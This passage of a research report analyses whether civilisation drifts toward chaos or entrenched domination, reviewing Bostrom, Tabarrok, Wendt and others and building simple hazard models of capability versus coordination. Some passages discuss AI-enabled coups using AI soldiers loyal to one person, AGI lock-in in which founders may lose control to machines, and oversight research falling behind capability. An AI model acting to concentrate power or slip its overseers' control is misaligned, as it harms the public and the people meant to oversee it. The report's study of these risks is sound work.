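Bostrom himself suggests a way to prevent chaos without domination. Several independent parties would have to agree before anyone could use the surveillance system, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose there are five such parties, and each would approve an abuse of the system 10 per cent of the time and a genuine emergency request 95 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, an abuse gets through once in 100,000 attempts, but almost a quarter of genuine requests fail. If any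 three are enough, the system approves 99.9 per cent of genuine requests and 0.9 per cent of abuses, so accountability doesn't have to make the system much less effective.

The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the keyholders decide independently. They would be wearing freedom tags too, so an official with access to every conversation in the world could learn which of them to threaten. After that, five keys would offer little more protection than one. J. Edgar Hoover had far less access, but he used wiretaps and kept files on the private lives of American politicians, and he ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, under eight presidents, until he died in office.

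This is the best support for the second half of convergence. Accountable surveillance may still be possible, but the institution running it would have to protect its overseers from its own operators for as long as the dangerous technology exists.

### Tabarrok's antidotes

Maxwell Tabarrok's reply to Bostrom, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues that free and rapid invention is a safer bet than a global surveillance state, because new technologies can be antidotes to dangerous ones. Vaccines, protective equipment or genetically improved immune systems could each limit an engineered plague. Tabarrok assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote of its own, and that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe. The only danger is then discovering technologies in the wrong order. Inventing more things at once makes a danger and its antidote more likely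 to arrive together, and inventing faster shortens any gap between them.

Drawing more balls at once helps only slightly. In an urn of 100 balls with one black ball and one antidote, the black ball comes out first half the time if people draw one ball at a time, and 45 per cent of the time if they draw ten at a time. With ten black balls and ten matching antidotes, the chance that every antidote is drawn in time is well under 1 per cent.

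Faster research helps more, provided that a black ball leaves people some time to respond. Suppose the antidote takes ten years to arrive and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent in each of those years, which makes the total risk 40 per cent. If research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the risk falls to 23 per cent. But this benefit lasts only if the urn eventually runs out of dangers. If it never does, faster research also opens gaps twice as often, so civilisation is exposed for as much of each century as before.

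Tabarrok's second argument is that strong states are themselves among the worst dangers on record. He points to the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and to mass killing under Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge. He says the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodians, but that is roughly the share who died under their rule from all causes, many of them from hunger and disease. He acknowledges that none of his examples reaches Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population. However, the governments responsible had far less power than the one in Bostrom's vignette.

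He also argues that a global state, which has to keep power to do its job, has reasons to crush dissent, hold back harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals, and develop the most dangerous weapons for its own use. Even its safety rules may backfire. If international bodies banned a cheaper method of enriching uranium, the companies making reactor fuel would obey, but the governments making bombs would carry on. States that could already tax carbon often subsidise fossil fuels instead, which suggests that a government with the power to solve a problem won't necessarily solve it.

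These are good reasons to fear a global surveillance state, though Tabarrok treats the Panopticon as more of a recommendation than Bostrom does. They are less useful as a reply to convergence, because the more dangerous he shows the state to be, the more his reply relies on antidotes, and he has no evidence that every danger has one. He allows that modest international oversight of nuclear weapons, AI and biological weapons could do some good without a global state. Bostrom recommends similar measures as a start, so their practical disagreement is mostly about whether they would ever be enough.

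### A world state that people accept

The political scientist Alexander Wendt also expects power to end up in one place, but for a reason that would make the result much less frightening. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) argues that people and states want *recognition* as well as safety. Recognition means that others accept them as having rights and can't kill or use them as they please. Without a world government, they can pursue recognition by war, and competition between them makes war steadily more destructive. Wendt thinks these pressures push the world through five stages.

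In the first stage, a *system of states*, every state regards the others as enemies. Strong states conquer weak ones, and equals wear each other out until they agree to recognise one another. This leads to the second stage, a *society of states*, like the one European rulers accepted in 1648, in which states respect each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. As these wars become more destructive, citizens grow less willing to die in those that don't threaten their country's survival. In the third stage, *world society*, states settle disputes peacefully and recognise each other's citizens too. But a revolution could still produce an aggressive state, and other states have no duty to help its victims.

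States therefore move to *collective security*, in which each defends all the others. Membership is still voluntary, so any state can withdraw and rearm. Weaker states and individuals want protection that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the strong, so they push for a *world state* that can enforce it. Wendt sees the great powers as the main obstacle, since they lose most by giving up their independence. He expects destructive weapons to spread until the great powers would lose more by refusing to join than by joining.

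In the working paper, Wendt says that a world state would not need a single army or a single leader. National armies could act under a joint command, and each country could keep its own culture, economy and local politics. A completed version of the European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify as a world state.

Wendt also uses recognition to answer the fear of domination. In his view, a conqueror could unite the world by force, but conquered people who lacked recognition would eventually try to break away. Only a state that recognises all its members as equals would be stable. He therefore predicts that the world will converge on a single authority, but denies that domination can last.

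However, he says that a world state could prevent members from leaving, and that it might earn legitimacy through prosperity and equal treatment as well as through democracy. A state that did not let members leave could provide both prosperity and equal treatment without giving anyone the means to remove its government. Its rule would still count as domination by the definition used here.

Other scholars have mostly objected to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Vaughn Shannon, in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), argued that Wendt had abandoned his earlier view that international politics is what states make of it. According to an abstract of the critique, the theory both neglects human choice and relies on it, and distracts from the conditions that would make a world state possible. *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations,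 argues that a fixed destination is hard to defend because past choices shape what institutions can later become. Wendt replied to Shannon in the journal that had published the critique, and in a 2015 talk he still held that a world state was inevitable.

The criticism seems right. Wendt allows the world to slip backwards for any length of time, because he expects two steps forward for every step back. When unequal societies last for centuries, he answers that people may not yet realise that they want recognition. With both allowances, it is hard to think of any history that would count against his theory. He also concedes that nuclear deterrence can make a tense stand-off more attractive than a world government, as it did in the Cold War, so his argument has to rely heavily on the desire for recognition.

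### Mutual restraint

Daniel Deudney, whose account of military technology Wendt relies on, thinks there is an alternative to both anarchy and a supreme ruler. His central claim in *Bounding Power* (2007) is that people are secure only if they avoid both extremes, because nothing restrains groups from attacking one another under anarchy or a ruler from attacking the subjects under extreme hierarchy. As weapons become more destructive and reach farther, people have to avoid both over a larger area. Gunpowder and artillery helped kings absorb the lands of feudal lords. Missiles and nuclear weapons now put countries within easy reach of one another, and Deudney concludes that security requires mutual restraint worldwide.

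He calls this third arrangement *negarchy*, in which the members restrain one another and any authority they share. His example, in the 1995 article *The Philadelphian system*, is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The states kept their own militias, the federal army was small, and power was divided among the branches of the federal government.

Mutual restraint held in the American Union for 74 years, but it did not protect the nearly four million people enslaved there by 1860. It ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. However, the war led to neither permanent disorder nor a ruler who could not be removed. The country emerged with a stronger central government and still held elections.

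Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's sites while the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, although neither had authority over the other. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Two armed rivals could therefore restrain each other, but only while both wanted to. The treaty also covered missiles, which are much easier to count than private biology experiments. Negarchy applied to the Panopticon would look much like Bostrom's independent keyholders, with different countries holding the keys.

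In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his 1795 essay on ending war, Immanuel Kant prefers separate states, even at the risk of war, to one power that absorbs all the others. He argues that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Orders in his day travelled by horse and sailing ship, and modern communications have made it much easier to govern at a distance. But a larger state also needs more layers of officials, each with a reason to hide bad news from the one above.

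### Would domination last?

A despotism that falls after 50 years is terrible, but it is not civilisation's final state. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how long a totalitarian regime could last. He observed that foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, while less committed leaders loosened the Soviet and Chinese systems after Stalin and Mao died. The existence of freer and richer countries also weakened these regimes, whose people and leaders could see the difference. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, and longer lives for its leaders would postpone the problem of succession. Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

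Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. The absence of foreign enemies would therefore have directly prevented only about 5 per cent of these removals, although foreign money and examples contributed to some of the others. A coup often replaces one dictator with another, however, so the fall of a ruler does not always end domination.

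Coups succeed when soldiers and officials change sides, so AI could make a large difference. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders have always needed many people's cooperation, and that AI workers and soldiers loyal to one person could replace those people. This would help someone seize power. It would also help them keep it, because the most common cause of dictators' downfall would largely disappear.

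Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could let an institution store a detailed account of its founders' goals, check its own copies for errors, and pursue those goals for millions or even trillions of years. This would prevent the gradual softening that Russell hoped for, since no new generation of rulers would take over. But the founders would have to state their goals precisely, and the machines would have to interpret them correctly in circumstances nobody foresaw. If the machines get the goals wrong, the founders may lose control to them.

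Better surveillance would also leave many dictators less ignorant, though information matters less to their survival than it might seem. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials reported imaginary harvests and tens of millions of people starved, yet the Communist Party stayed in power. By 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million, but the government still collapsed within months. The government knew a good deal about its opponents but could no longer count on Soviet troops, or on enough of its own people being willing to shoot.

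Past dictatorships therefore give good reason to expect domination to end if it depends on human soldiers, officials and heirs, but they are a poor guide to a world government that needs none of them. Wendt's prediction has a similar weakness. He expects unequal rule to fail partly because suppressing people's desire for recognition takes a lot of resources, but it would take fewer if machines could watch and punish people efficiently. A ruler would still depend on whoever maintains the machines and can change their instructions, unless machines do that work too.

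## A simple model with two growth rates

A growing ratio of capability to coordination capacity does harm only if something connects it to danger. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that even a constant gap may be unsafe. They define the gap as the capability of AI systems minus society's capacity to control them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, and whether the gap grows can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If capability is 200 and control is 100, and both grow by 3 per cent a year, the ratio stays at 2 while the difference doubles about every 23 years.

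The model in this section is this report's own illustration. It adds the missing connection by making the yearly chance of disaster depend on the ratio. The numbers are rounded to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. The model helps identify which assumptions make convergence inevitable and how much they have to change before it isn't.

### From growth rates to survival

Call capability K and coordination capacity C. Both start at 1. Capability grows at a continuous rate of a per year, and coordination capacity at b. The hazard rate for chaos, or chaos hazard, is

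h0 × K^e / C^f

where h0 is the hazard today. The exponents e and f are *elasticities*. When capability rises by 1 per cent, the hazard rises by about e per cent. When coordination capacity rises by 1 per cent, the hazard falls by about f per cent. If both elasticities are 1, the hazard is proportional to the ratio of capability to coordination capacity.

Since K grows at rate a, K^e grows at rate ea. In the same way, C^f grows at rate fb. The hazard therefore shrinks at the rate fb − ea if fb is larger than ea, and otherwise stays level or grows. A hazard that shrinks at a steady rate has a finite sum even over infinite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never gets past 1. Here the sum is h0/(fb − ea). The chance of never falling into chaos is exp(−sum), where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. This is the standard survival formula, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential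 Risk and Growth*, also use. It gives

long-run survival = exp(−h0/(fb − ea)) if fb is greater than ea, and zero otherwise.

Suppose the hazard today is 0.1 per cent a year, capability grows at 2 per cent, and both elasticities are 1.

| Growth of coordination capacity | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| 2.1% | 91% | 53% | 37% |
| 2% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
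| 1.9% | 90% | 18% | 0 |

The last column shows that convergence is inevitable only in the infinite limit. If the growth of coordination drops from 2.1 to 2 per cent, the chance of lasting forever falls from 37 per cent to zero. Over a century the same drop makes almost no difference, and even at 1.9 per cent half of all civilisations would last more than 500 years. For anyone concerned with the next hundred years, today's hazard matters far more than which rate is ahead. If the hazard were 1 per cent a year instead of 0.1, the chance of surviving the century would be 39 per cent with coordination growing at 2.1 per cent, and 35 per cent with coordination growing at 1.9.

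When the two rates are equal, the hazard is constant. Under any constant hazard above zero, the cumulative risk approaches 100% over time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a constant hazard, as Shovelain and Turchin did before they let the number of dangerous agents grow.

### Capability can grow faster

If capability grows at 3 per cent a year and coordination at only 2 per cent, the probability of long-run survival is zero when both elasticities are 1. If f is 2 instead, fb is 4 per cent, so the hazard shrinks by 1 per cent a year and the probability of long-run survival is 90 per cent. The ratio of capability to coordination capacity still keeps doubling about every 70 years.

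An elasticity of 2 is plausible. Suppose an engineered plague can happen only if someone obtains a dangerous sample and then releases it without being stopped, and doubling coordination halves the chance of each step. The chance of both then falls to a quarter. The elasticity could equally be below 1, for instance if new treaties mostly cover dangers that older treaties already covered.

The growth rates also depend on the choice of index. If we measured coordination by the square of the old index, its growth rate would double and its elasticity would halve, although nothing in the world would have changed. Only the products ea and fb affect survival, so we can conclude very little from capability growing faster than coordination unless we also know how each of them affects the danger.

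The hazard might not follow a power law. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes one version in which the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, and another in which it levels off at a ceiling. If the logarithmic rule is applied to capability, the hazard grows much more slowly. Suppose coordination never improves, capability grows at 3 per cent a year, and the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent a year and rises by 0.1 percentage points each time capability grows 2.7-fold. After a century the hazard is 0.4 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent if it were proportional to capability, and the chance of having survived is 78 per cent instead of 53. Survival forever is still impossible under either the logarithmic rule or a ceiling, however low, because the hazard never falls.

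Safety research could also be much more powerful than a power law allows. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI lab in which every unit of safety knowledge cuts the hazard by the same proportion. Each year of research at the baseline rate cuts the remaining hazard at any given capability level by about 64 per cent. Knowledge that grows by a fixed amount each year can then keep up with capability that grows exponentially. This is a generous assumption. Gan set the strength of safety research to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about how far a safety regime would reduce the risk, and in the baseline no knowledge goes out of date as models improve.

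### When growth stops

The 90 per cent figure in the top row of the table holds only if coordination outgrows capability forever. If both stop growing after 200 years, the hazard stays at the level it has reached by then, about 0.014 per cent a year. A civilisation that survives those 200 years has an even chance of lasting another 5,100, but no chance of lasting forever.

Even a hazard that keeps falling may not fall fast enough to prevent disaster. Suppose it starts at 0.1 per cent a year and falls to half of that after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on. The sum of the yearly hazards is infinite, so disaster is certain eventually, although half of all civilisations last for more than 100,000 years. If the hazard instead falls to a quarter of its starting value after 100 years, a ninth after 200, a sixteenth after 300 and so on, the sum is finite and the chance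 of surviving forever is 90 per cent. A few centuries of observation could not show which of these sequences would continue forever.

Some recent models avoid the problem by assuming that the danger ends. In Gan's model, AI progresses from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the baseline, the danger stops there, so the sum covers only that period. The sum can still be large, and the scenario Gan uses has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan also separates *state risk*, which accumulates each month that a dangerous capability exists, from *step risk*, which comes with each increase in capability. If all risk were step risk, a civilisation could make the sum finite by stopping development of dangerous technologies. The hazard formula above contains only state risk, so stopping development doesn't help enough.

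The gap closes in a different way in Kim's (2026) *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*. Technology and its governing institutions each follow an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, with institutions starting later, and the social burden is the area between the curves while technology is ahead. Kim took the timings from the European Union's AI Act, which came into force 20 months after the launch of ChatGPT, with a further two years for the rollout. Starting a year earlier would have cut the burden by 64.2 per cent, and halving the rollout time would have cut it by 30.3 per cent. Much of this difference comes from how the model is defined, since starting a year earlier moves the midpoint of the institutional curve by a year, while shortening the rollout by a year moves it by only six months. The burden is finite because both curves flatten out at the same height. This might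 describe a single technology that matures before the law catches up, but it assumes from the start that the gap cannot keep widening.

### Backup copies

To last forever, a civilisation must keep improving its safety, but the improvement can be very slow. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider an entity that keeps copies of itself in different places. Each copy has the same chance, μ, of being destroyed in a given period, independently of the others, and surviving copies quickly replace lost ones. The entity dies only if all N copies are destroyed in the same period, which has probability μ^N.

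With a fixed number of copies, death is eventually certain. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that survival becomes possible if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time, as long as the base of the logarithm is less than 1/μ.

Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year, and the entity starts with one copy and adds another every time its age increases fivefold. It has two copies from year 5, three from year 25 and four from year 125. After a million years it has only nine. Its chance of surviving forever is about 44 per cent. Each new copy makes total failure ten times less likely in any given year, but the time until the next copy is added is only five times as long as before, so the risk in each stretch is about half the risk in the previous one. If the entity added a copy only when its age increased twentyfold, the risk would roughly double from one stretch to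 the next and the entity would certainly die eventually.

Independent settlements, or independent institutions that can each stop a dangerous project, might protect a civilisation in the same way. Coordination would then not have to grow as fast as capability. But copies that fail independently are hard to find. Car makers, for example, turned out to depend on the same pigment factory. Sandberg and Armstrong allow for some correlation between failures. Even if the same safety required the square of the original number of copies, that number would still need to grow only very slowly. But they expect that in practice the main risks will be those that strike every copy at once. If that shared risk never falls towards zero, no number of copies is enough. A world government creates this kind of shared risk, because it is a single institution whose failure affects everybody.

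### Danger on both sides

So far, more coordination has always meant less danger. The argument about domination denies this, since the powers that restrain plotters can also make a ruler impossible to remove. To include it, write R for the ratio K/C, keep both elasticities at 1, and add a domination hazard that rises as coordination gains on capability:

total hazard = h0 × R + d0/R

where d0 is the domination hazard when R is 1. Let h0 and d0 both be 0.1 per cent. At R = 10, where capability is far ahead, the chaos hazard is 1 per cent a year and the domination hazard only 0.01 per cent. At R = 0.1 they swap places. At R = 1 each is 0.1 per cent, for a total of 0.2 per cent.

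No value of R gives a lower total hazard. The product of the two hazards is h0 × d0 for every R, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The total therefore cannot fall below 2√(h0 × d0), which is 0.2 per cent a year here. Even if the ratio stays at its best value throughout, half of all histories end in chaos or domination within about 347 years. If either growth rate is one percentage point higher than the other, half end within about 196 years.

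This is the strongest argument for convergence that a model with two growth rates can offer. It holds for any pair of growth rates, including those where capability doesn't grow faster than coordination. If coordination grows faster than capability, the result is domination, and if it grows more slowly, the result is chaos. A perfect balance only delays whichever comes first, so the model allows a narrow path between the two dangers, but nobody can stay on it forever.

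### Lowering the floor

The floor of 0.2 per cent depends on the domination hazard being an exact mirror image of the chaos hazard. Suppose coordination has an elasticity of 2 against chaos, as in the plague example, while the domination hazard is still d0 × C/K. If capability grows at 3 per cent and coordination at 2 per cent, both hazards shrink by 1 per cent a year, and the long-run chance of survival is 82 per cent. Both hazards shrink whenever capability grows faster than coordination but less than twice as fast, so a range of growth rates is safe rather than a single ratio.

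The outlook is worse if capability makes domination more likely. In the formula, greater capability protects people against domination, as it might if ordinary citizens held most of it. AI soldiers loyal to one person would have the opposite effect. Suppose the domination hazard is instead d0 × C × K, so that it rises with both capability and coordination. The floor then rises with capability. At 2 per cent growth, half of all histories end within about 104 years, even if coordination is always at its best level.

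A third factor could also lower both hazards. *The new comparative economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) describes one in ordinary government. It compares a society's losses from disorder, such as theft and monopoly, with its losses from dictatorship, such as seizure of property by officials. A society can leave business to market competition, rely on private lawsuits, regulate, or put the state in charge. Each successive option gives officials more power, which reduces disorder but increases the scope for dictatorship. The best choice has the lowest total loss, just as the safest ratio has the lowest total hazard.

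But some societies have a better set of choices than others, which Djankov and colleagues attribute to *civic capital*, roughly a society's ability to get its members to cooperate. They argue that Sweden could try laissez-faire or socialism and still achieve decent results, while property in Albania would remain insecure even with a perfect balance. Education can improve the set of choices. Larger-scale production can worsen it by creating more opportunities to take other people's property, so growing capability might raise the floor by itself. A society can also recover from the losses they describe, unlike chaos and domination.

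In the two-hazard model, accountability might act as this third factor. Courts that officials can't ignore would make rulers easier to remove, and might make people more willing to report a plot to the police. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have modelled a state and a society that strengthen each other. If improvements of this kind reduce h0 and d0 by 1 per cent a year and R stays at its best value, the total hazard starts at 0.2 per cent and shrinks by 1 per cent a year, so the chance of long-run survival is again 82 per cent. Halving both constants only once would extend the 347 years to 693, but the end would still be certain. Improvements of 1 per cent a year also wouldn't be enough if capability grew two percentage points faster than coordination, because the chaos hazard would still rise by 1 per cent a year.

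Expert opinion offers a little evidence on whether the two dangers can fall together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. Assuming practical efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by nine percentage points to 12 per cent, and their estimate for centralisation of power was 11 per cent. Expected severity fell for every risk in the survey, so the experts evidently didn't think that such efforts would simply exchange misuse for concentrated power. However, one of them called power centralisation perhaps the most persistent risk, because it reinforces itself. The model also requires a fall that continues year after year, which is much more than the one-time fall in the survey.

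### Disasters that end

All these results assume that chaos and domination are permanent. Suppose instead that a civilisation enters a bad state at a rate of 0.2 per cent a year and leaves it at 1 per cent a year. Every civilisation still enters the bad state eventually, but good periods last 500 years on average and bad ones 100, so in the long run it spends one sixth of its time in the bad state.

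Chaos and domination, as defined here, are permanent, so the hazards should count only disasters that turn out to be permanent. Most of the collapses and tyrannies in the historical record were temporary, so their overall frequency shouldn't be used to estimate the hazards.

If only one of the two states is temporary, histories still eventually end in the other. Suppose domination ends at a rate of 1 per cent a year, chaos is permanent, and rulers prevent chaos while they are in power. With both hazards at 0.1 per cent a year, half of all histories end in chaos within about 760 years. If both states were permanent, half would end in one or the other within 347 years.

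Escape from a bad state, like survival, depends on a sum of yearly chances. A regime with a constant 1 per cent chance of falling each year is certain to fall eventually. If that chance starts at 1 per cent but shrinks by 1 per cent a year, as it might if the rulers keep improving their surveillance, the yearly chances add up to only 1 over all time, and the regime has a 37 per cent chance of lasting forever. Domination that is not permanent by nature might therefore become permanent because the chance of escape shrinks too quickly.

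*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) treats collapse as recoverable, with its depth and the recovery time depending on how a civilisation was governed. It assumes that highly centralised societies keep a moderate amount of their technology and recover fairly quickly through orders from the top, that oligarchies fall further and recover more slowly, and that societies with widely shared power have redundant institutions and a wider range of outcomes. These are assumptions, not findings about real collapses, and the one about centralised societies seems optimistic if the collapse begins by destroying the central authority.

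### When capability changes coordination

The model so far lets K and C grow independently, but the telegraph and the census increased both. The simplest way to include coupling is to let capability add directly to coordination:

yearly increase in C = bC + kK

Let capability grow at 3 per cent, coordination at 1 per cent on its own, and k be 0.1 per cent.

| Year | K/C without coupling | K/C with coupling |
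|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 55 | 15 |
| 300 | 403 | 19 |

With coupling, the ratio levels off at (a − b)/k, which is 20. As capability gets further ahead, its contribution makes up a larger share of coordination's growth, until the two grow at the same rate. The effect is fairly small in the first century, so someone looking only at that period might reasonably conclude that the ratio was growing without limit.

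A stable ratio isn't enough to make civilisation safe. If both elasticities are 1, the hazard levels off at 20 times its starting value, or 2 per cent a year, and disaster is still certain eventually. If f is 2, the hazard rises for several decades and then falls, and the long-run chance of survival is about 76 per cent. Without the coupling, that chance would be zero even with f at 2, because the hazard would grow by 1 per cent a year. Under this kind of coupling, the sum of a chaos hazard over time stays finite only if coordination has a larger elasticity than capability.

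Capability can also undermine coordination. If k is −0.1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, coordination capacity grows at first, then shrinks, and reaches zero after about 152 years. For AI, even the sign of k is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that defensive uses of AI can make societies more resilient, but describes efforts to build such resilience as uneven and largely untested.

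*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models one way that growing capability can weaken an agreement. Two countries agree to pause the development of frontier AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats late in the pause can catch up faster than one that cheats early. In the paper's example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it cheated at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later. As the pause continues, the other country has less time to notice and respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. After month 18.9, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of the countries.

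Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both sides carry out verified safety research during the pause, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The example is only illustrative, but none of these changes by itself comes close to the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed. The agreement is weak because it freezes the AI models but lets the number of chips grow. Capping the number of chips as well would remove this particular time limit, though someone would have to verify the cap too.

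*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI doing the research on both capability and oversight, with a fixed share of its labour going to oversight. Progress in each field depends on one parameter for how much extra labour helps and another for how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio of oversight to capability goes to zero if the first parameter minus the second is lower for oversight than for capability, and grows without limit if it is higher.

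The share of labour given to oversight affects its long-run level relative to capability only if the difference between the labour and difficulty figures is exactly the same for both fields. For capability, Li and colleagues use 1.40 for labour and 1.01 for difficulty, a difference of 0.39. If oversight had the same labour figure but a difficulty of 1.10, its difference would be 0.30, and it would fall further and further behind whether it received 5 per cent of the labour or 95 per cent. If both figures were the same for the two fields, a 10 per cent share of labour would leave oversight at about 5 per cent of capability in the long run, and a 50 per cent share would make them equal.

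Spending on oversight can still be worthwhile, as Li and colleagues point out. A budget that can't change the final ratio may delay the moment when the ratio becomes dangerous. In another of their examples, a growing share of labour moves to oversight until almost none is left for capability, yet oversight still grows only half as fast as capability. Under the hazard formula used here, even that could be survivable if the elasticity is 1 for capability and more than 2 for oversight.

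Coupling can also fail because it acts too late. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (Cattani, 2026) adapts predator-prey equations to societies. In the model, complexity, pressure and disorder in information destabilise a society, while resilience and legitimacy steady it, and each affects the others after a delay. A long enough delay can destabilise a society that would be stable if these effects were immediate.

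A version with one variable shows how this happens. Suppose institutions correct an imbalance at a rate of 10 per cent a year, but act on old information. The imbalance dies away if the correction rate multiplied by the delay is less than π/2, or about 1.57, which allows a delay of nearly 16 years. With the 25-year lag that Ogburn found in American forestry policy, institutions would keep correcting long after the original imbalance had gone, causing swings that get bigger over time. Institutions that correct faster can tolerate less delay, only about three years at a rate of 50 per cent a year. So a constant lag can be dangerous even though, as the earlier arithmetic showed, it keeps the ratio of capability to coordination constant. However, Cattani's equations don't establish that growing swings lead to permanent collapse.

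### When people choose the rates

Every version so far takes the growth rate of capability as given. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), probably the closest published model to the two-rate model, two competing firms instead choose how fast to develop. A safety threshold, which could stand for alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster has a positive hazard that never falls as the distance grows, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

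If both firms race, they move steadily further above the threshold and disaster is certain to happen eventually. If they start at the threshold and keep pace with it, they survive forever. The technology is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the firms do.

When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but lasting restraint is not. When the hazard is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, and the outcome can depend on what the firms expect of each other. A higher hazard can therefore make people safer by leading the firms to choose restraint over racing, which can't happen in a model with fixed growth rates.

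The hazard may have to be very high before restraint is more profitable than racing. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when they develop at full speed, safety advances at half that speed, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Both firms then gain more by racing than by keeping to the threshold unless the hazard exceeds 5 per cent a year. At 4 per cent, half of such races would end in disaster within about 17 years, yet the firms would still do better by racing. They count only their own lost profits, and in this example the model requires them to discount future profits by more than 10 per cent a year. Governments might choose differently. Faster safety research helps, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

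The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that there is no risk below the threshold. If a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year remained there, even perfectly disciplined firms would eventually meet disaster, though half of such worlds would last almost 700 years. The model also leaves out domination, since the leading firm earns more than its rival but never gains the power to stop it from competing.

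### Which assumptions matter

In the table below, today's hazard of chaos is 0.1 per cent a year, and so is today's hazard of domination where it is included. Elasticities are 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Assumption | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability grows at 2%, coordination at 1.9% | Coordination grows at 2.1% | Long-run survival rises from 0 to 37%, but 100-year survival only from 90% to 91% |
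| Capability grows at 3%, coordination at 2% | Coordination's elasticity is 2 | Long-run survival rises from 0 to 90% |
| Capability grows at 2% and coordination at 3%, forever | Both stop growing after 200 years | Long-run survival falls from 90% to 0 |
| Chaos is the only danger | Add a mirror-image domination hazard | Half of histories end within 347 years or sooner, whatever the growth rates |
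| The constants in both hazards are fixed | Accountability lowers both by 1% a year, with the ratio at its best value | Long-run survival rises from 0 to 82% |
| The two hazards are mirror images; capability grows at 3%, coordination at 2% | Coordination's elasticity against chaos is 2 | Long-run survival rises from 0 to 82% |
| Bad states are permanent | Civilisations leave them at 1% a year | They spend one sixth of their time in a bad state |
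| Capability grows at 3% and coordination at 1%, independently | Capability adds to coordination, with k at 0.1% | The ratio levels off at 20, but long-run survival is still 0 |
| The same coupling | Coordination's elasticity is 2 | Long-run survival rises from 0 to 76% |

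## Growth models in which society pays for safety

In the model with two growth rates, the modeller chooses how fast coordination capacity grows, but real societies can respond to danger. People in rich countries pay for safer cars and cleaner power stations than their grandparents could afford, and they might also pay for protection against catastrophe. The wealth created by growth in capability would then fund some of the restraint that this growth makes necessary.

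Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop this idea in the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. They conclude that anyone who cares about the long-term survival of civilisation should usually want technology to advance faster, even if that is more dangerous for a while.

### Speed without policy

They begin with a world in which nobody pays for safety. The level of technology, A, keeps rising, and each level has its own hazard rate. The hazard rate can rise or fall from one level to the next, since one advance may help people engineer pathogens and another may help them make vaccines. The risk from each level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time civilisation spends there, so faster progress reduces that risk, much as faster research shortens the wait for an antidote in Tabarrok's argument.

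If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for cumulative risk to be finite, speeding up therefore makes survival more likely. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping is the worst choice, because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

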